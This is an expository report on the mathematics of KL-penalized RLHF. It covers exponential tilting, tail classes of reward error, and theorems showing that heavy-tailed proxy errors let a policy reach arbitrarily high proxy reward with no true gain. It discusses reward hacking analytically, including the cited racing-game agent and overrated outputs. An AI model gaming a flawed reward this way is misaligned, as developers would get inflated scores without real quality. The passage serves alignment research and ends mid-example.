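# Exponential tilting and why exponential tails decide what KL-regularized optimization achieves

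## What are a proxy reward, a KL penalty and the tail of a distribution?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs with a higher learned score for quality, while a penalty keeps the model close to where it started. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. With this penalty, the ideal trained model is given by *exponential tilting*, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by the exponential of a multiple of the score, then rescales the results to sum to one. The learned score always contains errors. Whether tilting improves the outputs or merely favors those with overestimated scores depends largely on how fast the probability of a large error falls compared with an exponential.

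### The training objective

RLHF begins with a *reference policy*, written π0. This is a language model that developers have already trained on a large body of text, and it assigns a probability to every output it could give to a prompt. Human annotators judge samples of outputs, typically by picking the better of two, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these judgments to give any output a number. That number is the *proxy reward*, U. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model, producing a new policy π that should make the following quantity as large as possible:

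E_π[U] − β KL(π‖π0)

The first term is the average proxy reward of outputs from π. The second contains the *penalty coefficient* β, so moving further from π0 is worthwhile only if each extra unit of divergence adds at least β units of reward. Developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. Some papers use a hard cap instead. For example, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows any policy that keeps KL(π‖π0) below a *KL budget* ε.

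*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the KL penalty mainly as a way to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. A reward model learns from limited data and biased annotators, so some of its scores will be wrong. They should be most accurate on outputs like those in its training data, and a policy that stays near π0 mostly produces such outputs. Experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) are consistent with this, since performance on the true objective began to fall once the divergence had grown too large. In an earlier example without such a penalty, Clark and Amodei (2016) trained an agent to play a racing video game on a misspecified reward, and it achieved a high score while failing to complete the course.

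### KL divergence

For two policies over the same set of outputs y, the KL divergence is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π0(y) ).

The KL divergence is the average log of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, weighted by the new probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

Suppose a reference coin lands heads half the time and a new coin lands heads 90% of the time. Heads is 1.8 times as likely with the new coin and tails a fifth as likely, so the KL divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. If heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0, switching to the new coin raises the average reward by 0.4. At β = 1 the penalty is 0.368, which leaves a net benefit of 0.032, and at β = 2 the penalty is 0.736, which is larger than the increase in reward.

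KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, but it isn't an ordinary distance because it depends on direction. Moving from a fair coin to the 90% coin gives a divergence of 0.368 nats, while moving back gives 0.511. A policy can stop producing some of π0's outputs and still have a small divergence from it. For example, a coin that always lands heads is log 2 = 0.693 nats from a fair coin. But if a policy ever produces an output to which π0 gives probability zero, the divergence is infinite. Because the average uses the new probabilities, even a huge change in an output's odds adds little to the divergence if the output stays rare. Raising an output's probability a millionfold, from one in a billion to one in a thousand, adds about 0.013 nats.

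A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole outputs is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the texts that the new policy writes. So we can reason about complete outputs, each with one probability and one reward, rather than individual tokens.

### True utility and error

Let V be the *true utility* of an output, the value that the developers actually want, and let X be the *error*, the difference between the proxy and the truth. Then

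U = V + X.

If the reward model gives an answer 5 points and its real worth V is 2, the error X is 3. This decomposition assumes nothing, because X is defined as the score minus V. Further claims about X, such as that it is independent of V or that large values of it are very rare, are assumptions. Adding a constant to V doesn't change how policies compare, so for convenience we can set the average of V under π0 to zero.

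The *true gain* from training is the average of V under the optimized policy minus its average under the reference policy. Averages add, so any rise in average proxy reward is the true gain plus the rise in average error. A rise of 3 points in U could be 3 points of real improvement, no improvement and 3 points of extra error, or a loss of 1 point in V and 4 points of extra error. The training objective contains only the total, so its reward term is the same in all three cases.

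Kwa and colleagues study how the tail of the proxy's error affects the true utility V gained by optimizing the proxy under a KL penalty. They claim that if the error is light-tailed and independent of V, weakening the penalty can raise true utility without limit, whereas if the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true utility than the reference policy. They call the second outcome, in which the true gain vanishes, "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure.

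### Tails

The *tail function* F̄(t) is the probability that the error on an output drawn from π0 exceeds t. It depends on both the reward model and the reference policy, because changing π0 changes the outputs and therefore the distribution of errors, even if the reward model stays the same. Only the right tail, which contains the large overestimates, matters here, because optimizing the proxy doesn't favor outputs that the proxy undervalues.

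Distributions that look alike near the middle can have very different tails. The table gives the chance of exceeding each of two levels under four standard distributions.

| Distribution | Tail function | Chance of exceeding 10 | Chance of exceeding 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | roughly e^(−t²/2) | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | about 10⁻²¹⁷¹⁵¹ |
| Exponential, rate 1 | e^(−t) | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ |
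| Weibull, shape 1/2 | e^(−√t) | 0.042 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Pareto, index 3 | t^(−3), for t above 1 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁹ |

A value above 10 is practically impossible for the normal, but has a probability of 1 in 22,000 for the exponential and 1 in 1,000 for the Pareto. Variance does not reflect this difference. The normal and the exponential both have a variance of 1, while the Pareto, which is the most likely to exceed 10, has the smallest variance at 0.75.

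A more informative comparison is the chance that a variable that has passed t also passes t + 1. For the exponential, this chance is 37% whatever t is. For the normal, it shrinks towards zero as t grows. For the Pareto, it rises towards one, and is 75% at t = 10 and 99.7% at t = 1,000. The exponential is the boundary between these two behaviours, so probability theorists use it as the standard for comparing tails.

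The formal definitions use the *moment-generating function*, M(θ) = E[e^(θX)], the average of e^(θX) under the reference policy. When θ is positive, e^(θt) grows as t increases while the probability of reaching t shrinks, and M(θ) is finite if the probability shrinks fast enough to outweigh the growth. For the standard normal, M(θ) = e^(θ²/2), which is finite for every θ. For the exponential of rate 1, M(θ) = 1/(1 − θ) when θ is below 1 and is infinite otherwise. For the Pareto, M(θ) is infinite for every θ above zero, because e^(θt) eventually outgrows any power of t.

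A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if M(θ) is infinite for every positive θ, and *light-tailed* if M(θ) is finite for at least one positive θ. It is *super-exponentially light* if M(θ) is finite for all θ. The normal distribution is super-exponentially light, while the exponential is only light-tailed. Every bounded variable is also super-exponentially light, so strictly speaking, any reward defined on a finite set of outputs is too.

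Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, prove that two other descriptions of a heavy tail are equivalent to this one. The first is that the ratio of the tail F̄(t) to the exponential e^(−μt) is unbounded for every positive μ. One direction of the proof is short, since M(θ) is at least e^(θt) F̄(t) for any t and must therefore be infinite if that product is unbounded. The second is that −log F̄(t) / t comes arbitrarily close to zero as t grows. For the exponential of rate 1 this ratio equals 1 at every t, while for the Pareto above it is 0.69 at t = 10 and 0.021 at t = 1,000. Kwa and colleagues use a slightly stricter version of the first description, in which the ratio of tail to exponential must tend to infinity. The difference matters only for tails that fall in irregular steps.

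A *Weibull tail with shape q* falls like exp(−t^q). It is exponential when q = 1, lighter than exponential when q is above 1, and heavy when q is below 1. Even when the tail is heavy, all the moments (the averages of X, X², X³ and so on) are finite, so a heavy-tailed distribution can have a finite variance.

A *regularly varying* or Pareto-type tail is heavier still. Following IEEE's *Heavily-tailed distribution*, it behaves like t^(−α) times a slowly varying function, which hardly changes when t doubles, as with a logarithm. Moments of order below α are finite and those above α are infinite. The Pareto in the table has a mean and a variance but no finite third moment. These labels describe only the far end of a distribution. At t = 10, the tail probability of the Weibull with shape 1/2 is 42 times the Pareto's, and the Pareto's becomes larger only near t = 290.

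The third family contains both of these kinds of heavy tail. A distribution on the positive numbers is *subexponential* if, for two independent draws X₁ and X₂,

P(X₁ + X₂ > t) / P(X₁ > t) → 2 as t grows.

For large t, the chance that at least one of two draws exceeds t is about twice the chance that a given one does, so a limit of 2 means that the sum is almost never large unless one draw is large by itself. The exponential fails this test because its ratio is 1 + t, which grows without limit. For variables that can be negative, as errors can, the definition applies to the positive part. Some heavy-tailed distributions also fail, but they are mathematical oddities. According to Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013), in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, practically every heavy-tailed distribution in applied use passes, including the Pareto, the Weibull with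 shape below 1 and the lognormal (the distribution of e raised to a normal variable).

Foss and colleagues show that multiplying a few light-tailed variables can produce a heavy-tailed one. The product of two independent exponentials exceeds t whenever both exceed √t, which happens with probability e^(−2√t), and that falls more slowly than any exponential. With normal variables, it takes three factors to get a heavy tail. An error that multiplies several mistakes together could therefore be heavy-tailed even if each mistake is light-tailed.

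Two branches of probability use the word "sub-exponential" in nearly opposite ways. In the definition above, "sub" describes the rate of decay, which is slower than exponential, so the tail is heavy. In concentration theory, which bounds how far random quantities stray from their averages, "sub" describes the size of the tail: X is sub-exponential if P(|X| ≥ t) is at most 2e^(−t/K) for some constant K. The normal and exponential distributions meet this condition, but the Pareto does not. Work on RLHF uses both meanings. Kwa and colleagues assume subexponential error, in the heavy-tailed sense, for one of their negative results, so a reader who assumed the light-tailed sense would get that result backwards. Zhang and colleagues use "sub-exponential" for the light-tailed case with shape 1, and reserve "heavy-tailed" for shapes below 1. (They write θ for the shape, which is q here; θ is also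 the usual symbol for the strength of an exponential tilt.) In this report, "subexponential", without the hyphen, always means the heavy-tailed class.

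## Why does the best policy under a KL penalty reweight outputs by the exponential of their reward?

Without a penalty, the policy with the highest average reward always produces the single highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even if the reward were perfect, because average reward gives no credit for variety. The KL penalty changes the answer. As long as the tail of U is light enough, exactly one policy maximizes E_π[U] − β KL(π‖π0):

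π*(y) = π0(y) e^(U(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π0(y) e^(U(y)/β).

The rescaling factor Z is the average of e^(U/β) under the reference policy, so Z = M(1/β), where M is now the moment-generating function of the proxy reward U. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so each prompt has its own Z.

The exponential comes from the logarithm in the KL divergence. Moving a small amount of probability onto an output y increases the expected reward by U(y) per unit moved, and increases the penalty by β(log(π(y)/π0(y)) + 1). If the reward gain minus the penalty increase were higher for one output than for another, shifting probability from the second to the first would improve the policy. At the optimum, U(y) − β log(π(y)/π0(y)) must therefore be the same for every output. The log of the ratio π(y)/π0(y) is then U(y)/β plus a constant, so the ratio is proportional to e^(U(y)/β).

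### The proof

This argument shows what an optimum must look like, but not that one exists. For a full proof, take any policy π and measure its divergence from π*. Since log π*(y) = log π0(y) + U(y)/β − log Z,

KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π0) − E_π[U]/β + log Z.

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E_π[U] − β KL(π‖π0) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The left side is the training objective. On the right, only the last term depends on π, and the divergence in it is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise. So the objective is at most β log Z, and only π* reaches that value.

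Dymetman (2026) proves the result this way in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and derives a consequence for training neural networks, which usually can't represent π* exactly. A policy falls short of the optimum by exactly β KL(π‖π*), so the best available network is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*).

That network need not resemble π* in other ways. Dymetman gives an example with five outputs, three valid with reward 1 and two invalid with reward 0. As β shrinks, the tilted distribution approaches the reference policy restricted to valid outputs. One candidate policy gives every event a probability within 0.07 of this limit, but it produces valid outputs only 93% of the time. Another puts most of its probability on one output, so its probabilities differ from the limit by as much as 0.54, but it produces valid outputs 98% of the time. When β is small enough, the second policy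 scores higher. Dymetman argues that training with a small β can push an imperfect network towards a handful of outputs in this way.

### An example with three outputs

Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt. The table shows their proxy rewards, their reference probabilities and the optimal probabilities at two values of β.

| Answer | Proxy reward U | π0 | π* at β = 2 | π* at β = 1 |
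|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0.70 | 0.538 | 0.235 |
| Good | 1 | 0.29 | 0.368 | 0.265 |
| Rare | 5 | 0.01 | 0.094 | 0.499 |

At β = 2, the weights are 0.70 × 1, 0.29 × e^0.5 and 0.01 × e^2.5, or 0.700, 0.478 and 0.122. Dividing each by their sum, Z = 1.300, gives the probabilities in the table. The average reward rises from 0.34 under π0 to 0.836, at a divergence of 0.156 nats, so the objective is 0.836 − 2 × 0.156 = 0.525, which matches β log Z as expected.

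At β = 1, the rare answer's weight is 0.01 × e^5 = 1.484, and Z = 2.972. The average reward is now 2.762, the divergence is 1.672 nats, and the objective is 1.089. Staying at π0 gives an objective of 0.34. Always giving the rare answer gives only 0.395, because the divergence rises to log 100 = 4.605 nats.

Halving β squares the factor by which tilting multiplies the odds between two answers. The odds of the rare answer relative to the plain one grow 12-fold at β = 2 and 148-fold at β = 1.

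Suppose that the scores of 0 and 1 are correct but the rare answer is really worth 0, so its whole score is error. Average true utility is 0.29 under π0. It rises by 0.078 to 0.368 at β = 2, but with the weaker penalty of β = 1 it falls by 0.025 to 0.265, even though the proxy reward improves in both cases. The tilt depends only on U, so it multiplies the probability of an overrated answer by the same factor as that of a correctly scored answer with the same U.

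### What the cumulant function gives

Let θ = 1/β be the *tilt strength*. The *cumulant function* of U, K(θ) = log M(θ), contains most of what we need to know about the optimal policies. Let π_θ(y) = π0(y) e^(θU(y) − K(θ)) be the reference policy tilted by e^(θU).

Differentiating K gives the average reward. The derivative of M(θ) is the reference average of U e^(θU), and dividing it by M(θ) turns it into an average under the tilted policy:

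K'(θ) = M'(θ)/M(θ) = E_{π_θ}[U].

The second derivative of K is the variance of U under π_θ. A variance can't be negative, so K is convex and the average reward never falls as θ rises. The average reward rises fastest where rewards under π_θ vary most.

The divergence follows from the log ratio of new to old probability, which is θU(y) − K(θ). Its average under π_θ is

KL(π_θ‖π0) = θK'(θ) − K(θ).

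Because βθ = 1, subtracting β times this divergence from the average reward gives the objective's optimal value, βK(1/β). When the penalty is strong, this value is roughly the reference policy's average reward plus its reward variance divided by 2β. Researchers in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning also use this quantity. For example, *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) takes it as the objective itself, so that a positive θ rewards variability in returns and a negative θ penalizes it.

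A small increase dθ in θ raises the average reward by K''(θ) dθ and the divergence by θK''(θ) dθ, so the divergence grows by θ nats per unit of reward gained. The penalty, which is β times the divergence, grows by βθ per unit of reward. At the optimum βθ = 1, so the penalty grows as fast as the reward and increasing θ further no longer improves the objective.

For a normally distributed reward with mean zero and variance σ², K(θ) = σ²θ²/2. The average reward is σ²θ and the divergence is σ²θ²/2, so the average reward equals σ√(2 KL). For other rewards, the same relation holds approximately for the gain over π0 when θ is small, provided that K is finite on both sides of zero. This may help to explain Bai and colleagues' 2022 finding that average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout RLHF training. This explanation is only partial, because a network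 may not pass through the exact tilted distributions during training. Korbak and colleagues noted that their own account did not yet explain the finding.

### The cheapest way to reach a given average reward

Tilting also solves a different problem: how to reach an average reward m with as little divergence as possible. Dividing the identity from the proof by β and rearranging shows that every policy π with average reward m satisfies

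KL(π‖π0) = θm − K(θ) + KL(π‖π_θ)

for any θ at which K(θ) is finite and the divergences are too. The last term is at least zero, so the cost is at least θm − K(θ). We can choose whichever θ gives the strongest bound:

KL(π‖π0) ≥ I(m), where I(m) = sup over θ of θm − K(θ).

The supremum (sup) is the least upper bound, which equals the maximum when there is one. If some tilted policy π_θ has average reward m, its KL divergence is θm − K(θ). This equals the lower bound I(m), so π_θ has the smallest divergence of any policy with that average. For the normal reward above, I(m) = m²/(2σ²), so doubling the average reward quadruples the minimum divergence.

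In the three-answer example, tilting at β = 2 reached an average reward of 0.836 with a KL divergence of 0.156 nats from the original policy. We could reach the same average by raising only the rare answer's probability, to 0.115, and keeping the other two answers in their original proportion, but the divergence would then be 0.183 nats. The extra 0.027 nats is exactly the KL divergence of this second policy from the tilted one. Tilting needs less divergence because it also gets some of its reward from the good answer, which is already common.

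*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives these results without calculus and shows when some tilt attains a given average reward. With finitely many outputs, such a tilt exists for every average strictly between the lowest and highest rewards. With infinitely many outputs, Dymetman's guarantee requires K(θ) to be finite for every θ.

The same reasoning covers a KL budget. For any positive θ, a policy within ε nats of π0 has an average reward of at most (K(θ) + ε)/θ. The tilted policy whose divergence is exactly ε reaches this bound at its own θ, so it is the best policy under the budget. A penalty and a budget therefore give the same family of policies, indexed by β for the penalty and ε for the budget. Cramér's theorem uses the same function I to describe how quickly the probability of an unusually large average falls as the number of independent draws grows.

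### Where the formula comes from

*More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) credits this result to a theorem that Josiah Willard Gibbs published in 1902, in work on the foundations of statistical physics. In that setting, reward corresponds to negative energy and β to temperature, so a cold system concentrates on low-energy states much as a weakly penalized policy concentrates on high-reward outputs. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) also describes the modern version as essentially Gibbs's principle in abstract terms.

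In 1975, Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan published the dual statement, that KL(π‖π0) is the supremum of E_π[f] − log E_π0[e^f] over functions f. Each f therefore gives a lower bound on the KL divergence, and the best bound among multiples of the reward gives the function I(m).

The control theorists Bert Kappen, in 2005, and Emanuel Todorov, in 2007, studied controllers penalized by KL divergence for changing how a system would behave on its own, and found that the optimal policies have this exponential form. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned the optimal policy in a 2019 paper on fine-tuning language models from human preferences, without a derivation or a reference. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022), Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues proved the result for language models and credited the control theorists with the method. According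 to Dymetman's later account, language model researchers had largely rediscovered the result independently.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the same formula as a Bayesian update. The reference policy is the prior, e^(U/β) is the evidence about each output, and π* is the posterior. This interpretation separates two ways training can fail, which are a bad target distribution and a network that approximates the target badly. If an overrated answer gains probability under π*, the fault is in the target, and a better optimizer would only reproduce it more faithfully.

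Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in 2023 to derive direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives U(y) = β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z. The β log Z term cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the model's probabilities can replace the reward.

### When no optimal policy exists

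The proof divides by Z, so Z must be finite. If Z is infinite, the objective has no upper limit, which we can show by capping the reward.

Let U_B be the smaller of U and B. Since e^(U_B/β) is never more than e^(B/β), the capped reward U_B has a finite Z_B, so it has a tilted policy π_B, which scores β log Z_B on the capped objective. This policy scores at least as much on the original objective, because U is never smaller than U_B and the penalty is the same. As B grows, Z_B rises towards Z, which is infinite, so β log Z_B grows without bound. Therefore, for any policy with a finite score, some π_B scores higher, and no policy is optimal. If π0 has a finite average reward, each π_B also has a finite average reward and a finite divergence.

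For example, suppose the outputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and output n has probability 2^(−n) and reward n. The average reward under the reference policy is 2. At β = 2, Z is 4.69, and the optimal policy has an average reward of 5.69, a divergence of 1.30 nats and an objective of 3.09. At β = 1, each term of the sum for Z is e/2 = 1.36 times the one before, so Z is infinite. Capping the reward at 10, 100 and 1,000 then gives policies with objectives of at least 4.6, 32 and 308. Z is finite only when β is above 1/log 2, or about 1.44.

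A KL budget still limits the average reward in this example. The earlier bound with θ = 1/2 shows that no policy within 1 nat of π0 can have an average reward above 2 × (1.546 + 1) = 5.09. An infinite Z at one value of β therefore means that that penalty is too weak, but a stronger penalty or a KL budget may still be enough. If Z is infinite at every β, the bound is infinite for every θ and doesn't limit the average reward.

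According to *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026), if Z is finite, β log Z is the least upper bound on the objective, but the tilted policy attains that bound only if its average reward is also finite. This second condition can fail at the smallest β for which Z is finite. If the density of U falls like e^(−t)/t², Z is finite at β = 1, but the tilted density falls like 1/t² and has an infinite mean. Policies can then get arbitrarily close to β log Z, but none reaches it. At any larger β, the tilted policy's average reward is finite and it attains the bound.

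Papers on language models and other generative models differ in how they treat the condition that Z is finite. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, require it explicitly, then assume that the reference distribution has bounded support, which ensures that the tilts they use are well defined. Dymetman's paper on the KL identity also states the condition, and the one on binary rewards assumes a reward with an upper limit. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, work with token sequences of bounded length, so Z is a finite sum. (Their β is the inverse of the penalty coefficient, which is θ here.) The Bayesian paper assumes that the reward is always negative "for technical reasons", which keeps Z below one. Subtracting a constant from U leaves the tilt unchanged, so any reward with an upper limit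 can be made to meet this assumption, but a reward without one can't. The proposition in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which proves the formula again for language-model agents, simply introduces Z as a normalizing constant.

Specialists in financial risk met the same difficulty before it came up in RLHF. They often start from a reference model of losses and compute the worst expected loss over all models within a fixed KL divergence of it, which is the KL-budget problem with losses in place of rewards. In *What's in a ball?*, Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) showed that when the reference model has a heavier tail than an exponential, there are models with infinite expected loss within any positive KL distance of it. If the reward under the reference policy had such a tail, even a very small KL budget would not limit the average reward.

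## How much KL does extra reward cost, and why is the exponential tail the dividing line?

A KL budget fails to limit a heavy-tailed reward because a policy can raise its average reward a lot by producing its highest-scoring outputs only slightly more often. If an output scores a million points, producing it once in every 100,000 responses adds 10 points to the average. The KL divergence required depends on how often the reference policy π0 already produces such outputs.

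### The cost of reward from the tail

Let F̄(t) now be the probability, under π0, that the proxy reward U exceeds t. If V is light-tailed, a heavy tail in U must come from the error X, because the sum of two light-tailed variables is light-tailed.

Choose a number of points to gain, c, and a high level t. Then raise the total probability of outputs scoring above t from F̄(t) to α = c/t, multiplying each one's probability by the same factor, and scale down all other outputs equally. The favored outputs score more than t each, so the average reward rises by about αt = c or more. The KL divergence is approximately

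α log(α/F̄(t)) nats.

Since α is less than one, this is at most c × (−log F̄(t)/t). The ratio −log F̄(t)/t is therefore approximately the KL needed per unit of reward when the policy gets that reward from outputs with reward near t.

For rewards that are never negative, this ratio, the KL per unit of reward, is the average hazard rate between 0 and t. The hazard rate is the slope of −log F̄(t), which Foss and colleagues call the hazard function in their textbook. Its value at t is the probability density of the reward at t, given that the reward is at least t. For an exponential distribution of rate λ, the hazard rate is λ everywhere. For a normal distribution it grows roughly in proportion to t, and for a Pareto distribution of index 3 it is 3/t, which shrinks as t grows.

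The table shows roughly how much KL divergence it takes to gain c = 10 points from outputs with rewards above 10,000, where α is one in 1,000, and above a million, where α is one in 100,000.

| Reward under π0 | −log F̄(t) | Nats at t = 10⁴ | Nats at t = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, index 3 | 3 log t | 0.021 | 0.0003 |
| Standard lognormal | roughly (log t)²/2 | 0.039 | 0.0009 |
| Weibull, shape 1/2 | √t | 0.093 | 0.0099 |
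| Exponential, rate 1 | t | 10 | 10 |
| Standard normal | roughly t²/2 | 50,000 | 5,000,000 |

For the three heavy tails, gaining the same 10 points takes less KL as the policy goes further out. With the Pareto, the gain is about 15 points rather than 10, because the average reward above t is 1.5t. For the exponential, each point still takes one nat, and for the normal, the KL per point grows in proportion to t.

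A policy with a normal reward can gain 10 points with far less than 50,000 nats of divergence by using less extreme outputs. If it produces only outputs scoring above 10, its average is 10.1 and its divergence is 53 nats. Exponential tilting reaches an average of exactly 10 with the minimum divergence, 50 nats. With an exponential reward, producing only outputs above 10 raises the average from 1 to 11 and takes 10 nats, while tilting takes 7.6 for the same gain. So when the tail is light, a policy gains reward with the least divergence by using outputs that score not far from the desired average. When the tail is heavy, the divergence needed for a given gain eventually falls toward zero as the policy uses more extreme outputs.

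This also explains when a penalty is strong enough. With penalty coefficient β, gaining c points from level t changes the training objective by at least about c × (1 − β × KL per extra point), which is an improvement if the KL per extra point is below 1/β. For an exponential reward of rate λ, the KL per extra point is about λ at every high level. If β is below 1/λ, gaining more points always improves the objective, and the objective has no upper limit. In the earlier example where output n had probability 2^(−n) and reward n, each extra point takes log 2 nats, which gives the threshold found there, β = 1/log 2. With a heavy tail, the KL per extra point falls below 1/β at some level for every β, so no penalty coefficient is large enough to keep the objective bounded.

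### With a heavy tail, any average reward is available at almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues make this argument precise in their Theorem 1. If the reward U is heavy-tailed under π0 and has a finite average, then for any target m and any positive ε, some distribution has an average reward above m and a KL divergence from π0 below ε.

To prove it, first subtract a constant from U so that its average under π0 is zero. Let a be the average of the rewards above t and b the average of the rest. Under π0, the overall average is F̄(t)a + (1 − F̄(t))b = 0. The new distribution P gives the rewards above t a total probability of α = c/t, so its average is αa + (1 − α)b. Subtracting the old average from the new one gives

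E_P[U] = (α − F̄(t))(a − b).

Here a is greater than t, and b must be negative for the original average to be zero, so a − b is greater than t. If α is greater than F̄(t), then

E_P[U] > (c/t − F̄(t)) × t = c − tF̄(t).

The term tF̄(t) tends to zero as t grows, because it is at most the contribution of rewards above t to the original average, and that contribution vanishes. So α = c/t exceeds F̄(t) once t is large enough.

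The probability ratio between P and π0 takes only two values, one above t and one below, so the divergence is exactly

KL = α log(α/F̄(t)) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − F̄(t))).

The second term is negative, since the outputs at or below t have become less likely. In the first term, log α is negative once t exceeds c. Dropping both leaves

KL < c × (−log F̄(t)/t).

A tail is heavy if the ratio on the right comes arbitrarily close to zero at high levels. We take c = m + 1 and choose a high level t at which tF̄(t) is below 1 and the ratio is below ε/(m + 1). The average reward under P is then above m and the divergence is below ε, which completes the proof.

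We can let c grow slowly with t to get a single sequence of distributions whose average goes to infinity while the divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail of index 3, and set α to t^(−0.8). The average rises by about 9.5 points at t = 10,000, with a divergence of 0.012 nats, and by about 24 points at t = 1,000,000, with a divergence of 0.0005 nats.

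Theorem 1 is about distributions of rewards, but a language model chooses tokens. Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models in their Theorem 3, assuming that the reward depends only on the finished text. The construction multiplies each text's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so the divergence between the two distributions of texts equals the divergence between the two distributions of rewards. A model can produce any distribution over texts one token at a time, by giving each next token its conditional probability given the text so far. Some policy therefore achieves the result in Theorem 1, provided that π0 produces texts with arbitrarily high rewards. This doesn't establish whether a training algorithm would find that policy.

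### With a light tail, a KL budget limits the average reward

Kwa and colleagues prove the converse in Theorem 2. If U is light-tailed, limiting the divergence also limits the average reward, and the largest possible increase in that average shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

The proof uses the bound found earlier for a KL budget, that any policy within ε nats of π0 satisfies

E_π[U] ≤ (K(θ) + ε)/θ

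for every positive θ. If U is light-tailed, K(θ) is finite for at least one positive θ, so the right side is a finite limit.

For the second part, we again assume that U has mean zero under π0. As θ shrinks, K(θ)/θ approaches the slope of K at zero, which equals this mean and is therefore zero. So for any small δ, we can choose θ small enough that K(θ)/θ is below δ/2. Any ε below θδ/2 then keeps the rise in reward below δ.

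Kwa and colleagues use a shorter argument. They use Lagrange multipliers to find the policy with the least divergence, recognize it as an exponential tilt, and observe that its average is finite. They assume that such a policy exists, which can fail even for a light-tailed reward, but the inequality holds either way.

The θ that minimizes (K(θ) + ε)/θ gives the tightest limit. For a normal reward with variance σ², that limit is σ√(2ε), which tilting achieves exactly. For an exponential reward of rate 1, the largest possible rise g satisfies g − log(1 + g) = ε. Both distributions in the table have a variance of 1.

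| KL budget ε | Largest rise, standard normal | Largest rise, exponential of rate 1 | Largest rise, any heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 | no limit |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.1 | no limit |
| 100 | 14 | 105 | no limit |

When the KL budget ε is very small, the mean reward rises by nearly the same amount for the normal and the exponential, because the variance determines what a slight tilt achieves. When ε is large, the exponential gains roughly one point for each extra nat, while a hundredfold increase in ε multiplies the normal's rise by only 10.

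Likewise, if the true value V is light-tailed, a policy's gain in V tends to zero as its divergence tends to zero, whatever happens to its proxy reward.

Zhang and colleagues observe that standard proofs using KL divergence depend on the moment-generating function and fail when it is infinite. Theorem 1 shows that this failure is not just a weakness of the proof method, because it constructs policies that would violate any proposed limit.

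### Where exactly the boundary lies

Let ℓ be the *lower limit* of −log F̄(t)/t, the smallest value the ratio keeps coming close to as t grows. ℓ is infinite for a normal distribution, λ for an exponential of rate λ, and zero for a heavy tail. The moment-generating function M(θ) is finite for every positive θ below ℓ and infinite for every θ above ℓ.

One half of the proof starts from a θ at which M(θ) is finite. Since M(θ) is at least e^(θt) F̄(t), we have

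−log F̄(t)/t ≥ θ − log M(θ)/t.

The last term goes to zero as t grows, so ℓ is at least θ. Therefore, M(θ) is infinite whenever θ is greater than ℓ.

For the other half, let θ < ℓ and choose μ between them. Beyond some level the ratio stays above μ, so F̄(t) < e^(−μt). M(θ) is at most 1 plus the integral of θe^(θt) F̄(t) over positive t. Beyond that level, the integrand is less than θe^(−(μ−θ)t), which shrinks exponentially, so M(θ) is finite.

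At θ = ℓ itself, M(θ) may be infinite, as for the exponential, or finite, as for the earlier density that falls like e^(−t)/t².

This also limits how much KL each further point of average reward requires. Along the family of tilted policies, that amount is θ nats, and only tilts with θ up to ℓ exist. With a standard normal reward, the next point requires about 10 nats when the average is 10, and the amount keeps rising without limit. With an exponential reward of rate 1, the next point requires 0.91 nats when the average is 11, and the amount never exceeds 1. With a heavy tail, ℓ is zero, so the minimum KL I(m) is zero for every average m above the original one.

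#### Finite moments are not enough

The lognormal and the Weibull with shape 1/2 have finite moments of every order, but ℓ is zero for both. For a positive reward, a finite moment of order k implies only that F̄(t) is at most a constant times t^(−k). The KL needed per unit of reward is then at least about k log t / t. This bound goes to zero for every k, and a larger k only delays it. So a finite variance, or even a hundred finite moments, doesn't guarantee that a KL penalty will limit the average reward.

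A test must use functions that grow faster than every power of the reward. Foss and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed positive variable, some function that grows more slowly than every exponential has an infinite average. For the Weibull with shape 1/2, e^(√t) is one such function.

#### Tails that fall in jumps

The ratio −log F̄(t)/t need not converge as t grows. Suppose a reward is nearly always 10, but can also be 100, 10,000, 100 million and so on, where each level is the square of the one before. Let the probability of exceeding each level s be e^(−s).

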